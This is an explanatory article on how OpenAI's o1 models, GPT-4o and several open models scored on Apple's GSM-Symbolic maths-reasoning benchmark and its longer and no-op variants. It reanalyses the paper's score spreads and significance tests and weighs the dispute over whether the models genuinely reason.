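# How OpenAI's o1 models and GPT-4o scored on Apple's GSM-Symbolic tests, and what the scores show about reasoning

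## The tests and the scores of the OpenAI models

GSM-Symbolic tests mathematical reasoning in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It changes the names, numbers or length of grade-school word problems from an older test to find out whether a model that solves the original can also solve the altered copy. Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and four co-authors built the test at Apple. They described it and their first results in *GSM-Symbolic* in October 2024 (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) and published the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason, but other researchers dispute this.

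The paper covers 25 models. Twenty-one are open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The other four come from OpenAI. GPT-4o was the company's general-purpose model at the time, and GPT-4o-mini was a smaller version of it. OpenAI (2024) released the other two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, only weeks before the paper appeared. They were an early preview of a new series trained to spend more time working through a problem before answering. OpenAI described o1-mini as smaller, 80 per cent cheaper than o1-preview and strongest at coding. On the day of release, the software developer Simon Willison explained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) that customers pay for the text an o1 model generates while it works on a problem, but cannot see it. Apple's researchers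 could therefore read the explanation that came with each o1 answer, but not the working that led to it.

### From one question to fifty sets

The older test, GSM8K, is a collection of about 8,500 problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to diagnose why models failed at maths that takes several steps. Even the largest models then did badly on it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models across many tests, reports that contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included if the two answers agreed. The standard solutions take two to eight calculations, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Most of the problems are for training, and 1,319 are for testing.

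By 2024 GPT-4o answered 95 per cent of the test questions correctly. That score is hard to interpret because the questions had been public for three years, and copies may have ended up in companies' training data. A model could then do well partly because it had seen the answers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 test questions at random and turned each into a template. They illustrate the method with a problem about toys. Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls came in the tube? The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. In the template, a program fills in the name from a list and chooses among "nephew", "cousin" and "brother". The three toy counts become variables *x*, *y* and *z*, each between 5 and 100. The total may lie between 100 and 500 and the answer between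 85 and 200, and one condition ties them all together:

*x* + *y* + *z* + answer = total

The program draws values that satisfy the condition and writes out a new question with its solution. One draw might give 40 blocks, 25 animals, 17 rings and a total of 190, which leaves 108 balls in the tube. Each new question, called a variant, takes the same steps to solve as the original.

The variants do tend to contain larger numbers than the original questions, though. In the toy example, the original total and answer both lie below the ranges in the template, so every variant has a larger total and a larger answer than the question about Sophie. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, compared the whole numbers in the variants with those in the 100 originals and found a clear shift towards larger values, with a maximum gap of 12 percentage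 points between the two cumulative distributions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also noticed more three-digit answers in the variants, but thought them harmless. They checked the calculations that one open model, Google's Gemma2-9b-it, wrote out in its answers, and found that 98.9 per cent were right on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the variants.

Apple's researchers also checked the quality of the questions. A program confirmed that each template gave the original answer when the original values were put back. Someone read ten random variants of every template. After all the models had run, any question that fewer than two of them had answered correctly was checked manually again.

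The researchers generated 50 variants of each of the 100 templates, changing the names and numbers, and arranged the 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100, with one variant from every template in each set. Each model's results consist of an average accuracy across the sets and a spread, which *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a commentary on the paper, defines as the standard deviation of the 50 accuracies. Each question is worth one percentage point, so a spread of 2 means that a model's score on a typical set is about two questions above or below its average. The spread is not a margin of error on the average, and a small spread may or may not indicate sounder reasoning.

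### Longer questions and irrelevant clauses

Three further versions make the questions shorter or longer. In the paper's example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. GSM-M1 removes one clause, here the price drop, which leaves a single multiplication, 60 × 0.60 = $36. GSM-P1 adds a clause to the original question that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. GSM-P2 keeps that clause and adds another, a 25 per cent discount on any bill above $10, which reduces the cost to $18. Mirzadeh and colleagues caution that an extra clause does not always add exactly one step. The discount clause, for instance, requires a comparison as well as a multiplication.

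GSM-NoOp also adds a clause, but the clause should not change the answer. ("No-op" is programmers' shorthand for an instruction that does nothing.) In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, a new reasoning model, and Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted five and answered 185. o1-mini's solution included the words "We need to subtract them from the Sunday total".

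Not everyone agrees that all such clauses are as irrelevant as this one, and the dispute is hard to settle because Apple released the GSM-Symbolic data but not the GSM-NoOp data. Later researchers have had to write their own clauses. For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three candidate clauses for each template. Results on new clauses are useful, but researchers cannot use them to check the 2024 GSM-NoOp scores question by question.

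### The scores

The table compares the four OpenAI models with four open ones: two from Google (Gemma2), one from Microsoft (Phi-3-mini) and one from Meta (Llama3). All the figures come from Mirzadeh and colleagues. Each score is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. For tests with 50 sets, the score is followed by the spread, rounded to one decimal place. "Original 100" means the GSM8K questions the templates were based on.

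| Model | GSM8K, full | Original 100 | GSM-M1 | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 ± 1.6 | 91.7 ± 2.0 | 81.1 ± 3.1 | 72.4 ± 4.6 | 54.1 ± 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.4 ± 1.6 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 93.9 ± 2.6 | 88.0 ± 3.4 | 63.1 ± 4.5 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 93.0 | 94.9 ± 1.5 | 94.5 ± 1.6 | 94.3 ± 2.6 | 89.1 ± 3.6 | 66.0 ± 4.6 |
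| o1-preview | 94.9 | 96.0 | 93.6 ± 1.7 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 95.4 ± 1.7 | 94.0 ± 2.4 | 77.4 ± 3.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 85.3 | 87.0 | 84.4 ± 2.4 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 68.1 ± 4.8 | 41.8 ± 6.0 | 22.3 ± 5.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 89.7 | 92.0 | 90.2 ± 1.9 | 88.3 ± 2.6 | 80.7 ± 4.1 | 63.4 ± 4.1 | 30.0 ± 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 ± 2.4 | 80.7 ± 2.9 | 63.4 ± 5.6 | 37.5 ± 5.8 | 18.0 ± 3.8 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 76.0 | 74.0 | 79.5 ± 3.6 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 53.8 ± 4.5 | 28.3 ± 4.4 | 18.6 ± 3.9 |

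The OpenAI models all score within a point of each other on GSM8K itself, and Gemma2-27b-it, a free model of moderate size, is about five points behind. From these scores alone, the gap between Gemma2-27b-it and OpenAI's best model would seem small.

Changing the names and numbers in the questions does not widen the gap between the models much. From full GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, GPT-4o lost 0.3 points, o1-mini 0.6 and o1-preview 2.2. Gemma2-27b-it and Llama3-8b-instruct each lost 1.4, less than o1-preview did. Of the eight models, only Gemma2-9b-it lost a lot (6.2 points). The 100 GSM8K questions that the templates were made from are a closer comparison than the full set, and against those o1-preview lost 3.3 points and o1-mini gained 1.5. But that baseline is a single run of 100 questions, so chance results on about three of them would be enough to account for o1-preview's loss.

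The models' scores diverge as the questions get longer. Between GSM-Symbolic and GSM-P2, which adds two clauses to each question, Llama3-8b-instruct's score fell by 46 points, Phi-3-mini's by 43, Gemma2-9b-it's by 37 and Gemma2-27b-it's by 25. GPT-4o's fell by 7 and o1-mini's by 5, while o1-preview's rose from 92.7 to 94.0. Of the five altered versions, o1-preview did best on GSM-P1, which is odd because longer questions shouldn't be easier. A difference of two or three points between versions probably need not mean much, unlike the gap on GSM-P2 between o1-preview's 94.0 and Gemma2-9b-it's 41.8.

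GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 19 points from GSM-Symbolic to GSM-P2. That drop is closer to Gemma2-27b-it's than to GPT-4o's, so the results do not divide neatly between OpenAI's models and the rest.

Adding the no-op clauses lowered every model's score. Measured from full GSM8K, as in the paper, o1-preview lost 17.5 points, o1-mini 29.1, GPT-4o 32.0 and GPT-4o-mini 40.0. GSM-Symbolic is arguably the fairer baseline, because the researchers added the clauses to its templates, but the losses from there are nearly the same, at 15.3, 28.5, 31.8 and 37.6 points. The four open models lost between 57 and 66 points from GSM8K. The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract is Phi-3-mini's drop in percentage points. Its score fell from 83.7 to 18.0, so it lost nearly four fifths of its correct answers. By the same measure, GPT-4o lost a third and o1-preview a little under a fifth.

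o1-preview did best on GSM-NoOp by a wide margin, but it still got more than 20% of the questions wrong, compared with about 7% without the irrelevant statements that the test adds. o1-mini, the other reasoning model, scored 11.4 points lower than o1-preview and only 2.9 points higher than GPT-4o.

### What separates the OpenAI models from the open ones

The table cannot establish that o1-preview's long working-out explains its lead over the open models, because the models in the top half differ from those in the bottom half in at least three ways: size, training data and extended reasoning. No open model in the paper has more than 27 billion parameters, and none had the o1 models' training in extended reasoning. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its four models or what it trained them on. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest better training data and better post-training (the tuning that follows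 the main training run) as possible causes.

Comparing OpenAI's own models helps a little in judging what extended reasoning adds. GPT-4o has no extended reasoning, yet it scored 88.0 on GSM-P2, one point below o1-mini and nearly 25 above the best open model. The o1 training therefore can't explain why GPT-4o does well on longer questions. GPT-4o-mini also lacks that training and scored 15.6 points lower than GPT-4o on the same questions, probably because it is smaller, though the two may also differ in other ways. Extended reasoning might explain o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o, which is six points on GSM-P2 and 14 on GSM-NoOp, but this is uncertain because o1-mini had the same kind of training and gained little.

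Every model got the same prompt, which suited some better than others. It told the model it was an expert problem solver, gave eight worked examples, and ended with the new question and the words "Let's think step by step." This was a standard way to run GSM8K, but it was close to what OpenAI was telling customers not to do with the o1 models. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* warned that worked examples and instructions to "think step by step" might not help and "can sometimes hinder" performance. VentureBeat's *How to prompt on OpenAI o1* reported the same advice in September 2024, when the models were new. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, OpenAI later gave firmer advice, recommending that users start without examples and telling them to avoid the phrase altogether.

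If the prompt made a difference, it most likely lowered the o1 scores, and the true gap between o1-preview and the other models would be somewhat larger. Nobody can tell how much larger, because Mirzadeh and colleagues report no run of the o1 models with only the question as the prompt. They say that the number of examples hardly mattered in early trials, but they don't say for which models.

In all eight examples, which Długosz and colleagues reproduce in full, the solution uses every quantity in the question. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, so she has $8 left. The examples may therefore lead a model to use every number it is given, including the irrelevant ones in GSM-NoOp. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on four open models by replacing the examples with eight that contained no-op clauses, and accuracy rose only slightly or fell. They report no such test for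 GPT-4o or the o1 models, which might have benefited more.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model except o1-preview and o1-mini, where OpenAI did not allow it. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one), so the same prompt should give the same answer. A post in *O1 is useless (for us and our use cases)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the launch restrictions, which fixed the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 1. The o1 models could therefore give different answers to the same question on different tries, and some of their spread comes from this randomness rather than from the new names and numbers. The amount cannot be large in absolute terms, since their spreads on GSM-Symbolic (1.58 and 1.82) are slightly below GPT-4o's 1.87.

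Several open models appear in the paper twice, once as a base model, which has had only its main training, and once in a version tuned to follow instructions. The more awkward problem is that many entries for the two versions are identical to the last decimal, when the versions should score differently. Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct are 20 points apart on GSM8K (55.8 and 76.0) but have the same average and spread on GSM-M1, GSM-Symbolic, GSM-P1 and GSM-NoOp. If these entries are correct, the base model's score rose by 13.6 points between the original 100 questions and their variants.

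Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open models again on the GSM-Symbolic questions, and the pairs came apart. Llama-3-8B scored 47.4 and its instruction-tuned version 69.9. Gemma-2-9b scored 61.1 and its tuned version 82.6. It looks as if results for the tuned models somehow found their way into the rows for the base models, though Mirzadeh and colleagues have given no explanation in the paper. This is why the table above has only instruction-tuned open models. All four of those held up reasonably well in the second run:

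| Model | GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues | GSM-Symbolic, Długosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 87.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 69.9 |

The differences range from 0.7 to 4.7 points. Długosz and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to changes in the models' files since 2024, and possibly to small details of prompt format. The original paper did not record which versions of the models it used. A few points either way would not change the overall findings on GSM-P2 or GSM-NoOp, but the second run included neither test.

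It also left out all four OpenAI models because of cost and technical difficulty. The o1-preview row in particular will be hard to check now, because OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page lists the model's only version, from September 2024, as deprecated.

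## The two readings of the scores

Apple's researchers and their critics largely accept the same scores but disagree about what they mean. Much of the dispute is about o1-preview, which did better than any other model on the hardest questions but still got 22.6 per cent of the GSM-NoOp questions wrong. Apple's researchers think a model that understood the questions would not make those errors. Their critics are more impressed that o1-preview made far fewer of them than the other models did.

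### The argument that the models do not reason

In the conference version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which a person or machine "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". They require the goal to be novel because a model could otherwise succeed by remembering a solution or copying steps it has seen before. A student who subtracts whenever a question contains the words "how many are left" will get many questions right without reasoning in this sense.

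Apple's researchers use "pattern matching" to mean something more flexible than reciting memorised answers. They think a model searches for the closest examples from its training and can match fairly abstract solution steps, but doesn't understand the concepts involved.

People who doubt that the models reason rely mainly on GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant clauses to maths questions. They argue that someone who understands a problem ignores such a clause, and o1-preview often fails to. In one question, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, all at today's prices. The irrelevant clause is that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. Liam should pay $291, but o1-preview took 10 per cent off everything and answered $261.90. In another question, someone buys ten $9 loaves and ten $3 muffins, and plans to donate three of the loaves and two of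 the muffins. The task is to work out how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39.

These mistakes look like the one Llama3-8B made with the kiwis, in that each time the model turned an irrelevant detail into a calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models commonly treated a discount as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. If o1-preview worked differently from a model with 8 billion parameters, one might expect its remaining mistakes to be different too. The researchers conclude that better training has made the failure rarer without removing its cause. In an appendix, they write that the o1 models have "significantly stronger results" than the open models but "still share similar limitations".

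The researchers also tried to fix the problem in some of the open models through prompting and training. They showed a model eight solved variants of a question, followed by a ninth variant with a no-op clause. Although the eight solutions contained the right steps, Llama3-8b-instruct improved only from 18.6 to 19.6 per cent and Phi-3-medium from 29.4 to 30.2. In a separate experiment, they trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions of the GSM-P1 type, and it got slightly better at GSM-P1 but worse at GSM-P2. They took this as a sign that more training data would not produce better reasoning.

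In the first of these experiments, though, two much weaker models improved greatly when they saw the eight solved variants. Gemma-2b went from 4.7 to 48.3 per cent and Mistral-7b from 16.2 to 62.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this "very notable" but don't explain it. Perhaps the weaker models copied the worked solution with new numbers, which would leave out the no-op clause. If so, pattern matching raised their scores, and a good score on GSM-NoOp is not always a sign of reasoning.

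The longer questions provide some separate support. Gemma2-9b-it lost 5 points between GSM-M1 and GSM-Symbolic, another 11 on GSM-P1 and another 26 on GSM-P2. If a model had the same chance *p* of getting each step right, it would solve a problem of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, and each extra step would lower its score by slightly less than the last. Gemma2-9b-it's losses grew instead, so they probably didn't come only from having more steps to get wrong. But the added clauses differ in difficulty as well as number, and a discount that depends on the size of the bill may be harder to work out than a change in price.

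Mehrdad Farajtabar, the paper's senior author, was blunter on X, where he wrote, "we found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted this summary in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (October 2024). According to The Decoder, Farajtabar accepted that the o1 models did better, but said they still made "silly mistakes". He expected more data, parameters and computing power to produce better pattern matchers but "not necessarily better reasoners".

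Marcus, who has criticised neural networks on similar grounds since 1998, went further than the paper and concluded that nobody could build reliable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on models that an irrelevant detail can mislead. He pointed out that Robin Jia and Percy Liang at Stanford had found a similar weakness in 2017, and that o1 also did worse at planning and multiplication as the problems got bigger. He proposes combining neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to variables, as algebra does. The AI researcher François Chollet also welcomed the paper, calling it "one more piece of evidence to add to the pile".

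### The argument from o1-preview

In their abstract, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current large language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". This claim covers all current models, so it has to hold for the best ones, but most of the paper's evidence comes from much weaker models.

Two of the paper's general statements are wrong about o1-preview. One is that accuracy falls and the spread grows "across all models" as questions get longer, but o1-preview did slightly better on GSM-P2, the longest version, than on GSM-M1, the shortest. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the model was robust at every level of difficulty, but left the general statement unchanged.

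According to the caption to the paper's chart of GSM-NoOp losses, more recent models declined more than older ones. But the two o1 models were the newest in the study, and o1-preview had the smallest loss in the chart. The open models do show this pattern, though partly because the losses are measured in percentage points. Mistral-7b-v0.1, an older model, scored only 44.5 per cent on GSM8K, so it could not have lost 60 points. As a share of their GSM8K scores, the open models in the chart lost roughly 60 to 80 per cent, whether old or new, while the OpenAI models lost between 18 and 43 per cent.

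Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the critics' case in issue 387 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, within days of the paper's release (Clark, 2024). He agreed that small models overfit, meaning that they learn a test's particular questions better than the skill it is supposed to measure. But he noted that larger models were less prone to this, and thought it a "very optimistic sign" that they coped so much better. He suggested that the most sophisticated models "may really exhibit some crude reasoning". The Decoder reported that OpenAI went further and regarded o1 as the first model that could reason.

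On this reading, the failure is a matter of degree. Adding no-op clauses lowered o1-preview's score by less than half as many points as GPT-4o-mini's. It would be strange to say that none of OpenAI's models reasons at all if the next one might lose five points and the one after that none.

### Whether fewer mistakes mean a different process

The critics' argument has a gap, because a model could make fewer mistakes without working any differently. If o1-preview and Llama3-8B both only matched patterns, but o1-preview had seen many more problems, including some with irrelevant details, it would still fail less often.

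The argument from similar mistakes also has a gap. Two students might both answer 185 to the kiwi question, one because he subtracts when he sees the word "smaller" and the other because she assumes that nobody would mention the small kiwis unless they mattered. Only the first has failed to think about the problem. And even if o1-preview's mistakes come from pattern matching, we can infer little from them about how it got the other 77.4 per cent right. People who understand arithmetic also make careless mistakes, so the premise that understanding a problem means ignoring every irrelevant clause is too strong without the word "usually".

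Farajtabar's distinction between better pattern matchers and better reasoners doesn't by itself settle how to read the scores. If he counts every improvement as better pattern matching, no score could prove him wrong. To test his claim, someone has to say in advance which questions a pattern matcher should fail.

The paper's definition of reasoning implies, roughly, that a pattern matcher should fail when the steps are new to it. GSM-Symbolic is a poor test of this because each variant takes the same steps as a public GSM8K question. GSM-P2 is a better test because Apple's researchers added two clauses of their own to each problem. They also link their definition to applying known steps to larger problems, which is close to what GSM-P2 requires. o1-preview scored 94.0 on GSM-P2, which is evidence that it can reason by the researchers' own definition.

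The scores don't prove that o1-preview can reason, because some of the combinations in GSM-P2 may have appeared in its training data. Discounts and changing prices are common in school maths, and OpenAI has not published that data. Still, the scores are much stronger evidence that o1-preview reasons unreliably than that it cannot reason.

### What changed in the published version

Mirzadeh and colleagues softened some of their claims before the conference. In the first abstract, they wrote that the performance of "all models" declined when only the numbers in a question changed. In the conference abstract, they removed the word "all".

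Dropping the word "all" was justified. The conference version shows results for number changes alone in six open models, and two of them did not decline. Llama3-8b-instruct scored 74.0 on the original 100 questions and 75.5 with new numbers, while Phi-3-medium scored 89.0 on both. The phrase "all models" remains in the introduction, but there it refers to results on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, where both names and numbers change. That claim is true of every model in the accompanying chart when the baseline is the full GSM8K test, but not of o1-mini when the baseline is the original 100 questions.

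The conclusion also changed and no longer reports large losses on GSM-NoOp for "all state-of-the-art models", although the abstract still does. The central hypothesis, that models cannot reason and try to reproduce steps from their training data, is worded identically in both versions of the abstract.

The researchers also removed a prediction. At the end of the first version, they note that GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic contain only grade-school maths, and say that the models' limitations are "likely to be more pronounced in more challenging mathematical benchmarks". The conference version leaves this out without explanation. The prediction was sensible at the time, because one would expect a model that can't reliably solve grade-school problems to do worse at mathematics that takes hundreds of steps.

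### Harder mathematics

Some later work seemed to bear the prediction out. *MATH-Perturb*, a benchmark from 2025, altered problems from a popular collection of challenging maths questions. Some changes kept the solution steps the same, and others required a different strategy. Models' performance dropped significantly. This suggests that altering questions could still lower models' scores on harder material, but a problem that needs a new strategy may also just be harder than the original.

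Mirzadeh and Farajtabar returned to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), written with other Apple researchers. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain difficulty the models' accuracy collapsed. Just before that point the models began to reason less, even though they had room to write more. The main objection, which Willison shared, is that long puzzles make a model run out of space for its answer. A tower of 15 disks takes at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, and a model that cannot list them all may still have a correct method for finding them. ForHackernews, a user of the forum Hacker News, quoted a rebuttal that reported preliminary tests in which several models wrote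 a short program to print the moves, and most of the programs were right. Neither side's evidence is conclusive, because a limit on space does not explain why the models reasoned less while they still had room, and the models could have memorised the program, which is a textbook exercise.

Since then, models have done far better at advanced mathematics than the 2024 prediction would suggest. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts *The Illusion of Thinking* with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with a famous research problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026. It still calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled".

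In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein also checked it and found that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge worked on the problem alongside Claude, so the proof is not the model's achievement alone, but Wright quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Has Solved Math’s Greatest Mystery*,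 2026).

Defenders of the 2024 paper can reply that finding proofs and ignoring distractions are different abilities. In people the two tend to go together. Vatter points out in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that students who can handle advanced material rarely get the basics wrong, whereas a model's abilities are much more uneven. His example is ChatGPT-5-Instant's failure on a proof exercise for first-year students, though he adds that OpenAI's reasoning models are much stronger. The conditions also differ. When a model writes a proof in Lean, a program can reject each faulty step and the model can try again. On GSM-NoOp it gets one attempt, with no check to catch the mistake of leaving out the small kiwis.

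The proof is strong evidence against the idea that language models in general can't reason, at least as Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning. Their definition requires logical steps towards a novel goal, and nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before. The proof does not show that Claude would ignore every no-op clause, or what o1-preview could do in 2024.

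## Whether steadier scores show sounder reasoning

A person who understands a problem should be able to solve it again with different numbers, so Mirzadeh and colleagues treat varying scores as a sign of weak reasoning. They write that even when only the names change, scores vary more than one would expect from "a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding". OpenAI's models varied the least, with spreads on GSM-Symbolic between 1.6 and 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 to 3.0 for the four open models in the score table. These smaller spreads don't by themselves show sounder reasoning, because a model with a very high average will have a small spread however it gets its answers.

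### How much a score varies by chance

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of answering each question correctly, and each answer is independent of the others. Its score on a set of 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/100)

This variation is 5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time, 2.2 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time, and zero for one that is always right. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) applied this reasoning to Apple's results in a critique also published in ICLR Blogposts as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They point out that people who reason correctly still sometimes add wrongly or miscopy a number, so some variation is normal.

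The table sets the formula's prediction beside the spread that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic, predicted | Observed | GSM-P2, predicted | Observed | GSM-NoOp, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| o1-mini | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
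| o1-preview | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

By chance alone, GPT-4o's scores on GSM-Symbolic would vary about half as much as Gemma2-9b-it's. They varied a little more than that. Relative to the variation expected by chance, Llama3-8b-instruct, which had the lowest score, was the steadiest model in the table, and GPT-4o was the least steady. This ranking means little, because fifty sets are only enough to estimate a model's spread to within about a tenth of its value, but there is no sign that OpenAI's models are steadier than their average scores imply.

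The paper also highlights the gap between a model's best and worst sets, which was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. These gaps add no information beyond the standard deviations. The highest and lowest of 50 scores usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.4 would produce gaps of about 13 and 15 points.

Every observed spread on GSM-Symbolic is smaller than predicted, probably because the questions differ in difficulty. A model that always solved 90 of the 100 templates and had an even chance on each of the other ten would average 95 per cent. The formula gives a spread of 2.2 points for that average, but the true spread would be 1.6 because only ten of the results can vary. Real models behave somewhat like this. When Długosz and colleagues reran the open models, Gemma-2-27b-it was either right every time or wrong every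 time on 56 of the 100 templates.

For the same reason, a small spread is poor evidence of reasoning. A model that had memorised the steps for 60 templates and always failed the other 40 would score exactly 60 on every set, but a careful reasoner's scores would vary by 2.2 points if it made random mistakes on one question in 20.

The GSM-NoOp results show that steadiness is not a lasting trait of the strong models. As the added clauses lowered their averages towards the middle of the scale, the spreads of GPT-4o and the two o1 models rose to between 3.8 and 4.6 points, close to the prediction.

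Mirzadeh and colleagues think the growing spreads on GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 fit their view that matching patterns gets harder as clauses are added. Ivanova and colleagues call the growth a trivial consequence of lower accuracy. Lower accuracy explains why the spreads grew, but not all of the increase, since Gemma2-9b-it's spread went from well below the formula's prediction on GSM-Symbolic to well above it on GSM-P2. Differences in difficulty can't explain the excess, because they can only make a spread smaller than predicted. Mistakes within a set may have been linked. Sets of fewer than 100 questions would also widen the spread, though the paper gives 100 for every version.

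### Whether scores really fell

Mirzadeh and colleagues also report that every model in their chart did worse on the variants than on the full GSM8K test. But when the baseline is instead the 100 GSM8K questions the variants were made from, o1-mini's small loss becomes a gain, and Phi-3.5-mini's loss grows from 2.8 points to 5.9.

Each baseline has a weakness. A score of 95 per cent on the full test is uncertain by only about 0.6 points, but most of the test's questions have no variants, and the 100 used as templates may happen to be slightly harder or easier than the rest. Comparing the variants with their 100 original questions avoids that problem, but a score on 100 questions is uncertain by about 2 points.

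In their significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues used the matched originals but ignored this uncertainty. They ran a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 sets with a fixed number:

*t* = (average on variants − original score) / (spread/√50)

For o1-mini this is (94.5 − 93.0)/(1.58/7.07), or about 6.7. A value that large would almost never arise by chance if 93.0 were the model's exact ability on the original questions, so the test gives a *p*-value below 0.001. But 93.0 comes from one run on 100 questions, and the paper itself argues that a single score of this kind is unreliable. Because the test treats that score as exact, even o1-mini's small gain comes out as highly significant.

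A rough correction is to treat the original questions as one more set, with a score that varies as much as the others. The uncertainty in the difference between the original score and the average of the other sets is then slightly more than one standard deviation of the set scores, whereas the paper's test used a seventh of one.

| Model | Change from matched originals | *p* in the paper | *p* with the original's error counted |
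|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.3 | below 0.001 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| o1-mini | +1.5 | below 0.001 | 0.35 |
| o1-preview | −3.3 | below 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | −7.9 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

None of the OpenAI models' changes is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. o1-preview's comes closest, and its true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of seven points to none. A real loss is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for one.

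Ivanova and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the OpenAI models with a different method, Fisher's exact test. It calculates how often two success rates would differ by this much if the underlying rate were the same. They found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models, including all four of OpenAI's. On GSM-NoOp, however, they found a significant drop for every model.

Of the four exceptions on GSM-Symbolic, Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are doubtful because both are among the base models with duplicated entries. When Długosz and colleagues reran Gemma-7b, its score fell by 0.3 points, compared with 24.4 in Apple's table.

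Fisher's test probably misses some real losses. It treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions, so differences in difficulty between templates count as noise. A loss too small to detect in one model may show up across many, so Ivanova and colleagues analyzed seven models from different families together. They found weak evidence of a general decline (*p* = 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest).

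Długosz and colleagues dealt with the differences between templates directly, using a mixed-effects model of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + difficulty of the template + effect of being a variant

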